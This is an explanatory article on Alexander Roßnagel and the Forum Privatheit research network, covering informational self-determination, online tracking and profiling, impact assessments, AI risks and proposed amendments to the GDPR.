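# Alexander Roßnagel and the Forum Privatheit on self-determination in the digital world

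## Roßnagel's role and how the network worked

Alexander Roßnagel is a German legal scholar who specialises in technology law, above all data protection. He spent much of his career as professor of public law at the University of Kassel, and since March 2021 he has headed the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. Alongside these posts he has been the speaker of the Forum Privatheit, a research network that studied privacy and self-determination under digitalisation with funding from the federal research ministry. The Forum worked in its original form until 2021. Roßnagel also became speaker of its successor, the Plattform Privatheit, which links the privacy research projects that the ministry funds.

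### Informational self-determination

The Forum's full name translates as "Forum on Privacy and Self-Determined Life in the Digital World". For a German lawyer, self-determination here means specifically that each person may in principle decide on the disclosure and use of their own personal data. In a lecture on the history of data protection in *Von Hessen in die Welt*, Roßnagel and Hansen (2022) date this right to 15 December 1983, when the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on that year's planned census. (Marit Hansen is Roßnagel's counterpart as commissioner in Schleswig-Holstein.) The German constitution does not mention data protection, so the judges derived the right from the guarantees of human dignity and the free development of the personality.

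The court argued that people who cannot tell what others know about them, and who suspect that someone is recording unusual conduct, will try not to stand out. They may stay away from a meeting or a citizens' initiative, which harms both them and a democracy that depends on their participation. The judges added that with automated processing no data is trivial, since a harmless detail can gain a new meaning when linked with others. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, provided that a clear statute fixes the purpose and the authorities collect no more than the purpose requires. Most of the census survived on these terms, but the court struck down, among other things, the plan to correct municipal registers with the census returns.

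Much of the detail is now in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. It places most duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. It also defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability, interests or behaviour. Credit scoring is an everyday example.

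The Forum's researchers doubted that this apparatus would keep working. In the programme for their 2017 conference, *Die Fortentwicklung des Datenschutzes* (Forum Privatheit, 2017), the organisers conceded that two core principles of data protection, collecting little data and tying them to a purpose, do not fit a world where people want to use data for many purposes nobody can foresee. In their report on the conference, *Datenschutz zwischen regulatorischer Reform und soziotechnischer Revolution*, Martin and Karaboga describe problems with consent as well. Some digital services have become infrastructure, so people who want to take part in society can hardly refuse them, and consent to the data processing becomes close to compulsory. Users also tend to give too much weight to the benefits, which are immediate, while the risks are remote or abstract, or fall on society as a whole.

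### Constitutionally compatible technology design

Roßnagel had been working on self-determination in the digital world long before the Forum existed. At the University of Kassel, he led the project group for constitutionally compatible technology design (provet) and directed the research centre for information technology design (ITeG). He was also the university's vice-president from 2003 to 2011.

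The group's name describes a research programme. A constitutional court usually decides whether a statute or an official act violates the constitution. Researchers on constitutional compatibility study the technology itself, while engineers can still change the design, and ask whether its general use would improve or worsen the conditions in which people exercise their basic rights. Constitutional clauses are far too abstract to build from, so in the early 1990s Roßnagel, Volker Hammer and Ulrich Pordesch developed a method for deriving designs from them. They called it KORA, short for the German for "making legal requirements concrete". It has four levels: legal requirements, legal criteria, technical goals and design proposals. For an office telephone system, the legal requirement is informational self-determination. One criterion that follows is that the employer should learn no more about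 calls than billing requires. The technical goal is then to keep full numbers out of the records, and the proposal might be a system that drops the last digits before storing a number.

Roßnagel explained the appeal of this approach for data protection in a 2020 Forum Privatheit press release, *Alexander Roßnagel wird Datenschutzbeauftragter des Landes Hessen*. If a system makes an intrusion technically impossible, nobody has to forbid, pursue or punish it. Article 25 of the GDPR contains a version of this idea, obliging controllers to practise data protection by design, which means building systems so that unwanted processing is impossible or limited from the start.

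Engineers may not be able to do this at a reasonable price. Frank Pallas, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Berlin, told the 2017 conference that workable approaches were still missing. Martin and Karaboga report him as saying that certain kinds of encryption can raise costs by 90 percent, so he wanted designers to weigh costs and benefits openly. The principle still holds, but his objection means that a legal duty to design well achieves little until several disciplines together have worked out what good design costs in a given system.

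### Partners, money and papers

The Forum assembled those disciplines after a political shock. Following Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance in 2013, according to Martin and Karaboga, the idea of studying privacy on a broad scientific basis found a ready hearing in the research ministry. In 2017 the network had these members:

| Institution | Discipline | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
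| University of Kassel, ITeG | Law; sociology | Alexander Roßnagel; Jörn Lamla |
| University of Tübingen, ethics centre IZEW | Philosophy | Regina Ammicht Quinn, Jessica Heesen |
| University of Duisburg-Essen | Psychology | Nicole Krämer |
| Fraunhofer ISI, Karlsruhe | Technology assessment | Michael Friedewald |
| Fraunhofer SIT | Computer science | Michael Waidner |
| LMU Munich | Information systems | Thomas Hess |
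| ULD, Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority | Data protection practice | Marit Hansen |

That makes seven, and the Forum still gave that number in December 2020. Friedewald and Stapf (2021), in *Forschung für ein selbstbestimmtes Leben in der digitalen Welt*, count eight, as does the Universität Kassel in *Scientific Coordination and Moderation of the “Platform Privacy” (PlattformPrivat)*. Kassel supplied two teams, which may explain the difference. Friedewald and Stapf say the project began in 2013, while the university and the Forum's programme say 2014.

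The network wrote for several audiences. Its white papers were longer studies of subjects such as public wireless networks, data in the workplace and, in 2018, online tracking. Its policy papers covered issues that politicians were dealing with at the time, including fake news, the German law on illegal content in social networks and, in 2020, the risks of artificial intelligence for human self-determination. Members also blogged about Germany's coronavirus warning app. Outsiders attended the annual conferences, and in 2017 more than 150 came from research, politics, business, public authorities and civil society. The conference proceedings were published as books.

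The Forum introduced Roßnagel as its speaker by November 2017 at the latest. At its conference that month, he opened the event alongside a representative of the ministry, gave one of the keynotes, and closed with a summary on the future of informational self-determination. Friedewald, whose institute coordinated the project, was the contact for the organisation. The 2020 press release also lists the speaker, project coordinator and press officer separately. As speaker, Roßnagel represented the network in public, but he did not manage the project or write all of its papers. The people who signed a white paper are responsible for its arguments, so attributing every Forum paper to Roßnagel would misrepresent his views.

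### From Forum to Plattform

Until April 2021 the ministry funded one consortium with a fixed membership. It then gathered all its interdisciplinary privacy projects under the heading "Plattform Privatheit" and funded a separate coordination project to support them. Friedewald and Stapf presented the plan shortly beforehand at a conference on data protection in the family, and expected more participants and more topics. The coordinators were to organise exchange among researchers, support young academics, take positions on current questions, talk to the public and look out for new themes. They also kept the Forum's name in use, and Roßnagel and Hansen lectured under it in Frankfurt in November 2022.

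The University of Kassel coordinated the Plattform with Fraunhofer ISI. The university lists Gerrit Hornung and Christian Geminn as project leaders and Roßnagel as the Plattform's speaker. So, as in the Forum, he spoke for the network while others ran the project. Hornung, a Kassel law professor, was managing director of provet from 2006 to 2011.

Friedewald and Stapf had spoken of three more years, but the coordination project lasted until December 2025. By then, a government reshuffle had turned its funder into the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space. The funding line has continued. reflecta's *IT Security*, an entry in a portal for grant seekers, gives 15 March 2027 as the deadline for new project outlines. Applicants can get money for joint projects of up to three years and must be willing to work with other consortia across disciplines. Such cooperation is the Plattform's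 principle, but the entry concerns research projects and does not mention a new coordinating office.

### The regulator as speaker

On 10 December 2020 the Hessian parliament elected Roßnagel commissioner for data protection and freedom of information, initially for five years from March 2021. Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in 1970 (Hessischer Landtag, *Feierlicher Festakt im Hessischen Landtag*, 2022) and set up the first supervisory authority in June 1971. The act had 17 sections and covered only machine processing in the state's own administration, according to an anniversary speech published by the transparency platform FragDenStaat. The authority's staff now deal with police and domestic intelligence, schools, hospitals, banks, websites and credit agencies such as Schufa.

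Roßnagel remained in office after his first term ended. The Hessischer Landtag's *Beschlussprotokoll* (2026) lists him as attending a committee of the state parliament as commissioner on 12 May 2026, and his authority, the HBDI, still had him at the head of its organisation chart on 20 August 2026. Neither document shows whether parliament had re-elected him or he was staying on until it elected someone.

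Roßnagel announced at his election that he would remain the Forum's speaker. He argued that supervisory authorities need to cooperate closely with researchers to keep up with technical development and get data protection into products early, and that researchers benefit from comparing their ideas with the daily demands and practical problems of supervision.

The 2017 conference offers some support for both halves of this. Philip Schütz, a political scientist, and Thilo Weichert, of the group Netzwerk Datenschutzexpertise, pointed out there that most authorities were short of money and staff, so they could hardly do much research of their own. Martin Rost of the Schleswig-Holstein authority asked what "risk" means in data protection. Organisations tend to multiply the size of a loss by its probability, but the risks they run are quite different from the risks they create for the people whose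 data they hold. Someone who inspects organisations is well placed to notice that difference. The mixture of regulators and researchers did not begin with Roßnagel, as the Schleswig-Holstein authority was a partner in the network years before he took office.

The commissioner's independence looks fairly safe. Parliament elects him, though on the proposal of the state government, according to DATUREX's *§ 9 HDSIG*, an unofficial translation of the act. The *Landeshaushaltsplan für das Haushaltsjahr 2026* (Hessisches Ministerium der Finanzen, 2026) funds him through a separate chapter of parliament's budget, not through a ministry he might have to inspect. The research ministry is a federal body, which a different commissioner supervises. The awkward overlap is within Hesse, where his authority is responsible for universities and research, including the University of Kassel. A complaint about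 how a Kassel privacy project handled its participants' data would go to an authority whose head speaks for the network to which the project belongs. He could leave such a case to his deputy, but someone would first have to notice the conflict.

The researchers' dependence on the ministry is the harder problem, and the contact is close. In the preface to a conference volume, the editors and the team of the Plattform Privatheit (2025) thank two ministry officials for their funding and committed support, and an employee of the agency that administers the grants for accompanying the research, the preparation of the conference and the publication of the book. Such thanks are customary and don't prove interference. The 2017 programme also suggests that the network was not tame. It included a whole session on state surveillance, with a proposal to add up all surveillance measures in one overall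 account. Roßnagel attacked the GDPR there for containing no rule aimed at the specific risks of big data or ubiquitous computing. Officials from the federal justice ministry and the European Commission answered him at the same event, and Paul Nemitz of the Commission replied that law in a democracy always results from compromise.

Still, the research ministry is not responsible for data protection law, so it has little to lose by letting academics criticise that law. If the ministry influences the research, it is more likely to do so through the choice of subjects. The change of 2021 gave it more control over that choice, because a consortium with a long grant can follow its own questions for years, whereas the Plattform consists of whatever projects the ministry decides to fund.

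Attribution remains difficult. The title slide of the 2022 lecture names both the Forum and the Hessian authority, and both speakers were serving regulators, so listeners could not easily have told whether they were hearing research findings or the position of an authority that can impose fines. Supervisory authorities also have their own interest in how certain debates end, such as whether they need more staff and stronger powers. This does not make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check who signed each text and in what capacity.

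## What the papers say about tracking, profiling and AI

The Forum analyses profiling in several publications, and an everyday shopping example shows how they fit together. A woman looks at prams on her laptop without logging in to the shop. The next day she opens the shop's app on her phone and finds a pram offered at a price calculated for her. By then someone has recognised both devices, combined their records, inferred that she is expecting a child, and estimated how much she might pay.

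Ammicht Quinn, Baur and colleagues explained tracking techniques in *Tracking* (2018) and asked whether the law allows them. In *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung* (2017), Friedewald, Bieker, Obersteller and four co-authors described how a company should assess the risks before it starts processing personal data. Hagendorff, Geminn and colleagues examined AI's risks to human self-determination in *Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz für die menschliche Selbstbestimmung* (2020). Of these three papers, Roßnagel co-wrote only *Tracking*. Maxi Nebel, of his Kassel group, is the only person who worked on all three.

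| Publication | Authors |
|---|---|
| Ammicht Quinn and colleagues, white paper on tracking | Regina Ammicht Quinn, Andreas Baur, Tamer Bile, Benjamin Bremert, Barbara Büttner, Olga Grigorjew, Thilo Hagendorff, Jessica Heesen, Nicole Krämer, Yannic Meier, Maxi Nebel, German Neubaum, Carsten Ochs, Alexander Roßnagel, Hervais Simo Fhom, Severin Weiler |
| Friedewald and colleagues, white paper on impact assessment, third edition | Michael Friedewald, Felix Bieker, Hannah Obersteller, Maxi Nebel, Nicholas Martin, Martin Rost, Marit Hansen |
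| Hagendorff and colleagues, policy paper on AI | Thilo Hagendorff, Christian Geminn, Jörn Lamla, Murat Karaboga, Nicole Krämer, Maxi Nebel, Markus Uhlmann |

AI-based profiling was also a main subject of the Forum's 2021 conference. Roßnagel contributed to the resulting volume, *Künstliche Intelligenz, Demokratie und Privatheit*.

### Recognising a device

Ammicht Quinn and colleagues define tracking as identifying and following people or things over a longer period. Binns (2022), in *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things*, defines it more narrowly. The data must come from several distinct contexts, and someone must keep, use or share them outside the context they came from. A shop that records visits only to its own pages, for its own use, is tracking by the Forum's definition but not by Binns's.

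Web pages, including those of most online shops, usually load material from other companies' servers, such as advertisements. Each of these companies can store a cookie, a small text file, in the visitor's browser and read it again when another page loads material from the same company. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues cite a study of a million popular websites, which found that 90 percent passed data to outside companies without users noticing. A social network's "like" button has the same effect, because the browser contacts the network's server as soon as the button appears, even if the visitor never clicks it.

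Users can delete cookies, so trackers have developed replacements that last longer. A supercookie, or evercookie, keeps copies of the same information in several places in the browser, and if the user deletes one copy, the tracker restores it from the others. Flash cookies used the storage of the Flash plug-in. They had no expiry date, and other browsers on the same computer could read them, even in private mode. Trackers can also misuse the browser's image cache. Browsers keep images to avoid loading them twice, and on the next visit they send the server a short code showing which version they hold. If a tracker gives every visitor a slightly different image, the code identifies the visitor.

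Fingerprinting can identify a device without storing a file on it. A hidden script collects features of the device and its software until the combination is rare or unique. The list of installed fonts helps because many programs install their own. Scripts could also read a battery's charge level and how fast it was charging or draining, until some browser makers blocked access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, found that 94.2 percent of browsers with Flash or Java switched on had unique fingerprints. That figure is out of date because Adobe ended support for Flash in 2020, but fingerprinting also works without Flash.

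Session replay scripts record a shopper's keystrokes and mouse movements and send them to an outside server. The shop can then replay her visit as she saw it.

Much of the tracking code on phones is in ready-made libraries that developers build into their apps. In a three-week trial with 20 participants, 75 percent of the apps they used tracked them. Apps can also recognise people by how they swipe and type. Companies use this to stop fraud in online banking, but Ammicht Quinn and colleagues point out that it could serve commercial purposes too. The phone's sensors provide another fingerprint, and trackers can infer people's interests from a record of the phone's movements.

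### Joining the records and setting the price

So far the shop knows a laptop and a phone, but not that they belong to the same woman. If she logs in on both with the same email address, the link is certain. The logins can be at different shops, since unrelated websites may pass her address to the same tracking company. Without a login, the company has to estimate. Two devices that use the same internet address are probably behind the same router, and similar locations and most-visited websites strengthen the guess.

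Trackers can also use ultrasound to link two devices. A website or television advertisement plays a tone at about 20 kHz, just above the range of adult hearing, and an app on a nearby phone picks it up through the microphone. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues cite research that found the code of one provider, Silverpush, in 234 Android apps.

Data brokers combine tracking data with information from other sources to infer a person's interests, shopping habits and social position. Advertisers bid in auctions to reach groups such as expectant parents. A shop can also predict what a customer is willing to pay by comparing that person's data with other customers' data.

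The authors accept that tracking is useful. It keeps goods in an online shopping basket, can save customers some searching, and pays for services that would otherwise cost money. They are more sceptical about individual prices. In economic theory, the seller gains from them, while customers benefit only if the seller rewards them for their data. Customers may also protest. When people learned in 2000 that Amazon had tested individual prices in the United States, its chief executive apologised and the company compensated nearly 7,000 customers.

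### What is wrong with the offer

The Forum's ethicists, Ammicht Quinn and colleagues, see problems beyond the price. They describe extensive tracking as reification, which means treating a person as a thing from which to extract value. Whoever tracks the shopper looking for a pram treats her visit as an opportunity to steer her towards a purchase. The ethicists also see intent to deceive in tracking methods that work inaudibly or resist deletion. Employers, insurers and lenders can use the same profile to sort her into a risk or income group when she applies to them. This conflicts with informational self-determination, because she no longer decides which facts from one part of her life become known in another.

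In November 2017 the Forum's researchers surveyed 441 people online about five methods. Tracking in video games was the best known, at 42.2 percent, and ultrasound the least, at 13.6 percent. After reading short descriptions of the methods, participants worried more and rated their ability to protect themselves lower than before. The sample was not representative, with an average age of about 32 and 45 percent students. The researchers also excluded the two middle answers when they analysed attitudes, which makes opinions look firmer than they were. Still, awareness was strikingly low for such a young group.

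In the authors' view, the GDPR's definition of profiling covers tracking, so the shop needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the customer's interests do not outweigh. The GDPR still applies if the profile uses a pseudonym. The woman can object to profiling for direct advertising without giving reasons, but for most other purposes she must point to her particular situation.

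Ammicht Quinn and colleagues apply the test to ultrasound. Suppose the pram shop plays a tone from the laptop to find the phone. Advertising is a legitimate business interest, so the shop passes that step. It has more difficulty showing that it needs ultrasound, because a login on each device would usually link them just as reliably. The shop could reply that only ultrasound finds devices whose owner has not logged in. But the phone's microphone also picks up conversations and signals from strangers' devices, and the shop's interest does not require secrecy. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues conclude that the customer's interests normally prevail.

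The remaining option is consent, which would require the shop to explain what it collects and why, and to get the woman's agreement for every device. In practice, she would be pairing her laptop and phone by hand. If the shop made a free service conditional on her agreement, her consent would probably not count as voluntary. Ultrasound tracking could be lawful on these terms, but few companies would want to use it that way.

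The authors put their hopes in a planned EU regulation on electronic privacy. The draft required consent for reading information from a device, whatever technique was used, and the European Parliament wanted to stop websites from shutting out people who refused. In February 2025, however, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Germany has had its own consent rule for access to devices since December 2021.

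Ammicht Quinn and colleagues already thought the draft too narrow, because most of the processing happens on the tracker's servers. They wanted one set of rules for the whole process, graded choices instead of "take it or leave it", and no disadvantages for people who opt out. They also proposed looking for ways to fund services without tracking and giving users a say in how companies use the knowledge gained from their data. Technical self-defence helps only in part, because browser extensions do not block tracking in most apps, and home network filters can block it on a smart television but may also block wanted content. In *Neue Tracking-Verfahren greifen immer mehr Daten ab* (2018), the press release announcing the study, the Forum warned that effective protection hardly existed.

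They also recommended that the law favour pseudonymous profiles, which are less risky if data leak. This would do little for the shopper, because a shop can overcharge "customer 48213" without knowing her name.

### Examining the risk before the launch

All these objections are easier to address before the shop has built its system. The GDPR requires controllers to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they start any processing likely to create a high risk for people, but it leaves the method largely open. Friedewald and colleagues proposed a procedure in four phases: preparation, assessment, implementation and review. The German data protection authorities tried it out in a simulation exercise, and the team then revised it.

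In the preparation phase, the shop first checks whether it needs an assessment. It consults the supervisory authority's list of mandatory cases, then the examples in the GDPR. These include extensive automated evaluation of people as a basis for serious decisions, large-scale processing of sensitive data, and systematic monitoring of public places. A working party of European data protection authorities added nine warning signs. At least three apply to the pram shop, because it evaluates its customers, combines data from different sources and does so on a large scale. If it infers a pregnancy, it may be handling health data as well. Each sign makes a high risk more likely, though one can be enough. If it is unclear whether an assessment is needed, the authors advise doing one. A shop that decides against it must record why.

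Management remains responsible even if it delegates the work. It should appoint a team with technical, legal and business knowledge, protect that team from the company's other goals, and ask its data protection officer for advice. The team describes the processing and its purposes and identifies everyone involved, including outside tracking companies. It also consults the people affected and determines the legal basis.

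The assessment phase begins by setting standards for judging the system, which Friedewald and colleagues take from the Standard Data Protection Model. This method from the German authorities turns the law into goals such as transparency, confidentiality and keeping data for different purposes apart. The assessment team then identifies possible attackers and other sources of risk, and determines how deeply the processing intrudes and how much protection people need. Finally, it evaluates the risk and chooses safeguards. For the pram shop, these might include keeping laptop and phone records separate unless the customer links them, deleting browsing data early and having no category for pregnancy.

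After the team reports, management decides whether to go ahead. The shop installs and tests the safeguards before it releases the system, and keeps the system under review afterwards. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the shop must consult the supervisory authority before starting.

The procedure is based on a distinction between risks to an organisation and risks to the people whose data it holds, which Rost, one of its authors, also drew at the 2017 conference. Ordinary risk management may accept a harm that is rare or affects few people. Friedewald and colleagues instead treat the company itself as a potential attacker on people's rights, so an inflated price for the pram counts as a harm even if the system works perfectly and no data leak. They judge risk by the depth of the intrusion and the danger to people's rights. They criticise the French authority's method because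 it expresses probability and damage in numbers, which they consider hardly feasible in practice.

They also reject the British authority's willingness to weigh safeguards against their cost, arguing that people's rights cannot depend on a company's budget. This is stricter than the GDPR, whose Article 25 expressly lets controllers consider the cost of implementation when they design a system. The law sets a minimum that controllers must meet whatever the cost, but above it they have more room to weigh costs than the authors suggest.

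The authors acknowledge that a gap remains because each controller examines only its own processing. The shop, the app developer and the data broker could each find their own part tolerable even if the combined effect on the woman is severe. Early German law was broader. Lower Saxony's act of 1993 required an examination of the effects on people's rights and on constitutional bodies, but by 2002 the requirement covered only the effects on rights.

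### What AI adds

Hagendorff and colleagues describe a sequence in which companies track behaviour, model it with machine learning, and then predict and influence it. The pram offer follows this sequence. AI makes the modelling more powerful because it can infer intimate facts from harmless-looking data, such as clicks or a phone's movements.

The authors see benefits in AI as well as threats. It improves medical diagnosis, transcribes speech for people with hearing impairments and can take over dangerous or tedious work. They expect large changes in employment, but do not expect machines to fulfil the old dream of freeing everyone for art and sport. They also do not equate self-determination with complete independence, because nobody can check all the technology they use. People must therefore trust programmers, companies and experts, and a society has to make that trust reasonable.

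Their evidence for manipulation is an experiment with more than three million Facebook users. Advertising matched to measured personality traits, such as extraversion, brought significantly more clicks and purchases than non-individualised advertising. This supports the worry about the pram but is weaker evidence about elections. The authors write only that the Brexit and Trump campaigns of 2016 "possibly" show the same effect at scale. Ferrarese (2020) dropped that caution in *Der Einfluss künstlicher Intelligenz auf menschliche Selbstbestimmung*, a short version for the public.

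Scoring could harm the shopper more directly. A score is a statistical projection, but it has real effects whether or not it is correct. For example, the shop might refuse to let her pay by invoice. The authors note that the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions does not cover such limits on payment. They see another gap where an employee formally makes the decision but in fact adopts the computer's result.

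Inferences can do harm whether they are right or wrong. A shop that correctly infers that a woman is pregnant may reveal something she has not told her employer. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, software cannot read emotions from faces as claimed, because the same expression does not reliably indicate the same emotion, and expressions vary with culture and situation. They also warn that fake images, videos and voices can mislead voters and help criminals impersonate people.

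### Fifteen recommendations

Ferrarese condensed the proposals into 15 numbered points. They fall into these groups according to who would have to act:

| Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Legislators and governments | Set fairness criteria democratically (1); regulate more strictly where AI could do more harm (2); leave room for co-regulation and self-regulation (3); keep the law up to date and bar the state from compiling personality profiles (7); establish for each field how AI affects self-determination (8); create a framework for public debate and strengthen data protection authorities and consumer organisations (13) |
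| Manufacturers, developers and operators | Assess their own systems first (4); prevent discrimination, starting with the training data (9); build in purpose limitation, data economy and protective default settings (10); make decisions transparent (11); commit to professional ethics (14); keep data confidential (15) |
| Supervisory authorities | Advise companies (5) |
| Consumer organisations, trade unions and professional associations | Represent those affected and set test criteria and rules of conduct (6) |
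| Developers together with consumers | Design AI jointly and strengthen consumers' critical judgement (12) |

The short version leaves out the full paper's call for a variety of decision systems. If every employer used the same biased software, an applicant it rejected once would have nowhere else to apply. The short version also states the fourth point more firmly than the full paper does. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that manufacturers classify how dangerous their own systems are, with penalties to deter deliberate misclassification. Without such penalties, the pram shop's supplier would have a strong incentive to call its pricing software harmless.

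For the shopper, the demands for transparency and purpose limitation matter most. The shop would have to tell her that it uses AI and explain both the general logic and the values behind the result. If the software treats an approaching birth as a reason to charge more, she should be able to find that out and criticise it. The proposed purpose limitation would also cover behavioural data that do not directly identify anyone, such as the data on the pseudonymous "customer 48213". In a Forum Privatheit (2020) press release, Geminn insisted that transparency and necessity must shape AI and that society should not abandon them under pressure from the technology.

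### What still holds in 2026

The papers' account of scoring, personalised advertising and cheap forgeries still describes current practice. Self-learning systems are still hard to explain, but the law is now clearer. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an Austrian credit check, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data. A company that claims trade secrets must submit them to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The AI Act has banned emotion recognition, which the papers criticised, at work and in schools since February 2025, except for medical and safety uses.

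The technical description has become outdated faster. Hagendorff and colleagues describe synthetic images as the product of two competing neural networks, one that generates pictures and one that scores how real they look. Many image generators now use diffusion instead, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

Their general picture of AI is also out of date. They distinguish existing "weak" AI, which is confined to one kind of pattern recognition, from "strong" AI, which can solve problems generally, and they call the debate about controlling strong AI purely speculative. General-purpose models now write software, prove mathematical theorems and carry out long tasks as agents, and developers routinely test whether these models deceive people or evade monitoring. Even in 2020 they were not entirely consistent about this, since they also recommended safeguards to stop AI from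 developing itself further and getting round data protection.

The woman in the pram example may now have an AI agent find and buy the pram, with access to her email and payment details. The shop then learns less from her clicks, but the agent's provider may learn about the pregnancy from her messages. Purpose limitation would forbid the provider to use that knowledge for advertising without a separate legal basis, but the line between permitted and forbidden uses is much harder to draw for an assistant that needs broad access to be useful than it was for a cookie.

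## Roßnagel's proposals for changing the GDPR

In February 2016, before the GDPR came into force, Roßnagel told a committee of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, that the final draft was disappointing. By October 2020 he and his Kassel colleague Christian Geminn had drafted 33 amendments, many only a few words long. The European Court of Justice has since closed some of the gaps they identified, but the European Commission has proposed the opposite of what they wanted on automated decisions.

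### Rules that are too abstract

In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum öffentlichen Fachgespräch zur Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, Roßnagel (2016) counted 45 articles on the substance of data protection in the 2016 draft of the GDPR. These were meant to deal with problems that German law covered with thousands of provisions. He argued that some of those provisions may have been unnecessary, but surely not all, so such a short text was bound to leave gaps.

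The GDPR's clause on legitimate interests, for example, does not specify which interests count or how to weigh them against those of the person concerned. In *Die neue Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, Roßnagel and Nebel (2016) expected companies and courts in each country to answer these questions according to their own legal traditions. The European Court of Justice can settle such questions, but only slowly. The GDPR also has 70 opening clauses, which let member states make their own rules on matters such as employees' data. Roßnagel compared the result to a Swiss cheese whose holes each country would fill differently.

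But Roßnagel did not always favour uniformity. The Commission had wanted 26 powers to add detailed rules itself, and he was pleased that only two survived. He argued that member states should experiment because nobody yet knew how the law should respond to new technology. A law cannot be fully uniform and also leave room for national experiments. To resolve this conflict, Roßnagel and Nebel proposed that the EU legislature regulate the most serious risks itself, which would give member states less reason to make their own rules.

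### The dispute over technology-neutral law

The GDPR is technology-neutral, meaning that it sets out duties without naming particular technologies. The same wording applies to a card index, a cookie and a neural network. Roßnagel considers this sensible as long as the aim is to avoid excluding later inventions. However, he objects that the legislators also made the law neutral about risk, so a small bakery's customer list is subject to the same conditions as Big Data analysis.

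Roßnagel wanted a special rule for cloud computing, under which regular independent certification could replace the customer's own checks on the provider. The main criteria for certification would be written into the GDPR. A company that hires another firm to process data is supposed to give that firm instructions and check that it follows them. This works with a local payroll office, but a small business cannot inspect a global cloud provider's data centres or tell the provider how to run them.

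Supporters of neutrality have good arguments too. According to the GDPR's preamble, people could circumvent a law that depended on particular techniques. Trackers similarly found ways around the deletion of cookies when users began deleting them. Technical rules also age quickly, and a clause on Flash cookies would have stayed in the law after Flash disappeared. General wording can cover products that its drafters did not foresee. In March 2023, for example, the Italian data protection authority used the GDPR to temporarily block ChatGPT.

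The GDPR takes some account of risk, since it requires impact assessments for high-risk processing and stronger security where the danger is greater. In Forum Privatheit's *Wie wir die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für Bürgerinnen und Bürger besser machen können* (2020), Roßnagel limited his criticism that the GDPR is risk-neutral to its basic principles, the conditions for lawful processing and people's rights. This narrower criticism is more convincing, because a sports club and a global platform rely on the same clause about legitimate interests.

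The EU's rules on eCall, the automatic emergency call system in cars, set specific data protection requirements for that function. Roßnagel, Geminn and colleagues (2019) cite them in *Evaluation der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* as proof that a law can be technology-neutral and still deal with a particular risk. The later amendments follow this model, regulating functions such as profiling rather than technologies such as cloud computing.

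### From evaluation to amendments

The GDPR required the Commission to evaluate it by May 2020 and every four years after that, and to propose changes where necessary. In November 2019 Roßnagel, Geminn, Nebel and Tamer Bile published their policy paper on the evaluation through the Forum. In the same month Roßnagel and Geminn completed a legal opinion for vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. The opinion, *Evaluation der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung aus Verbrauchersicht* (2019), proposed 28 changes to the GDPR's wording. They revised it as part of the Forum's work and published it as a book, *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung verbessern* (2020), which proposed 33.

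A consumer lobby commissioned the original opinion, and the book takes a consumer's point of view, as its subtitle indicates. It is therefore unlikely to give a neutral account of what the changes would cost businesses.

Most of the additions in the book concern manufacturers. A dentist, for example, is responsible as the controller for practice software that she cannot alter. The conference of German data protection authorities had proposed obliging manufacturers to design products that allow their customers to comply. Roßnagel and Geminn adopted this text and added the enforcement powers for the authorities that the conference had left out.

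Some amendments would have reduced the burden on controllers. One, also borrowed from the conference, concerned everyday dealings in which people expect their data to be processed. For example, a tradesman noting a customer's address would have to explain his data processing only if the customer asked. This exemption would not apply if he passed the data on, used them for direct advertising or built profiles.

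### Profiling and data avoidance

The GDPR has few rules specific to profiling. Apart from the right to object, the main one is Article 22, which restricts profiling that leads to a fully automated decision. All other profiling only has to meet the general conditions for processing data. A company can therefore rely on its legitimate interests to build a detailed profile, although this carries much more risk than keeping an address list.

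Roßnagel and colleagues wanted the GDPR to forbid profiling by default and allow it only for purposes the legislature decides are justified. The GDPR already forbids processing sensitive data, such as health data, except in listed cases.

The 33 amendments do not include such a list. They would require controllers to tell people about any profiling, including its extent, content, aim and purpose, and would rule out a child's consent to it. These changes are much easier to pass, but they do not solve the main problem, which is that someone who learns that a shop is profiling her still has to find grounds to stop it. The list would have been hard to draft because it would have to cover fraud detection, music recommendations and credit checks, but without it nobody can judge whether the general ban would work.

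The proposal on data avoidance is more complete. Under the present principle of data minimisation, a controller may process only the data necessary for its purpose, but it chooses the purpose itself. A music app whose purpose is to play songs does not need to know where its users are. If the company redefines the purpose as playing songs that suit the listener's surroundings, location data become necessary. Before 2018, German law dealt with this by requiring controllers to consider data avoidance when they chose the purpose.

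Roßnagel and Geminn would add to Article 5 a requirement that controllers choose and design their systems with the aim of processing as little personal data as possible. Authorities could then impose fines for violations. An app might have to let users choose a mood instead of recording their locations. A business could fairly object that this lets an authority second-guess its product design. Roßnagel and Geminn reply that the words "as possible" limit the duty to what is proportionate, but they do not explain how much convenience a company would have to give up to avoid processing a given amount of data.

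### Moving data and knowing who has them

Article 20 gives people a right to data portability. They can obtain the data they have "provided" to a company in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format and take them to a competitor. The right applies only if the processing is based on consent or a contract. Its main purpose was to make it easier to leave a social network.

The right to data portability covers data that a user has "provided". This clearly includes what the user types in, but companies can argue that it excludes search histories, playlists and fitness readings. Roßnagel and Geminn would replace "provided" with "caused", because these data exist only through the user's behaviour. Companies can also hand over emails as PDF files or chats as screenshots, which are common formats that other services can do little with. The amendment would require an interoperable format,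 meaning one that other services can process, and leave the details to the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the supervisory authorities. It would also preserve the right after a contract ends, for as long as the company still holds the data.

Other EU laws now cover part of this. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to let users transfer data generated by their activity, with continuous, real-time access. That goes further than the proposed amendment, but only for a handful of companies. Article 20 still applies to everyone else.

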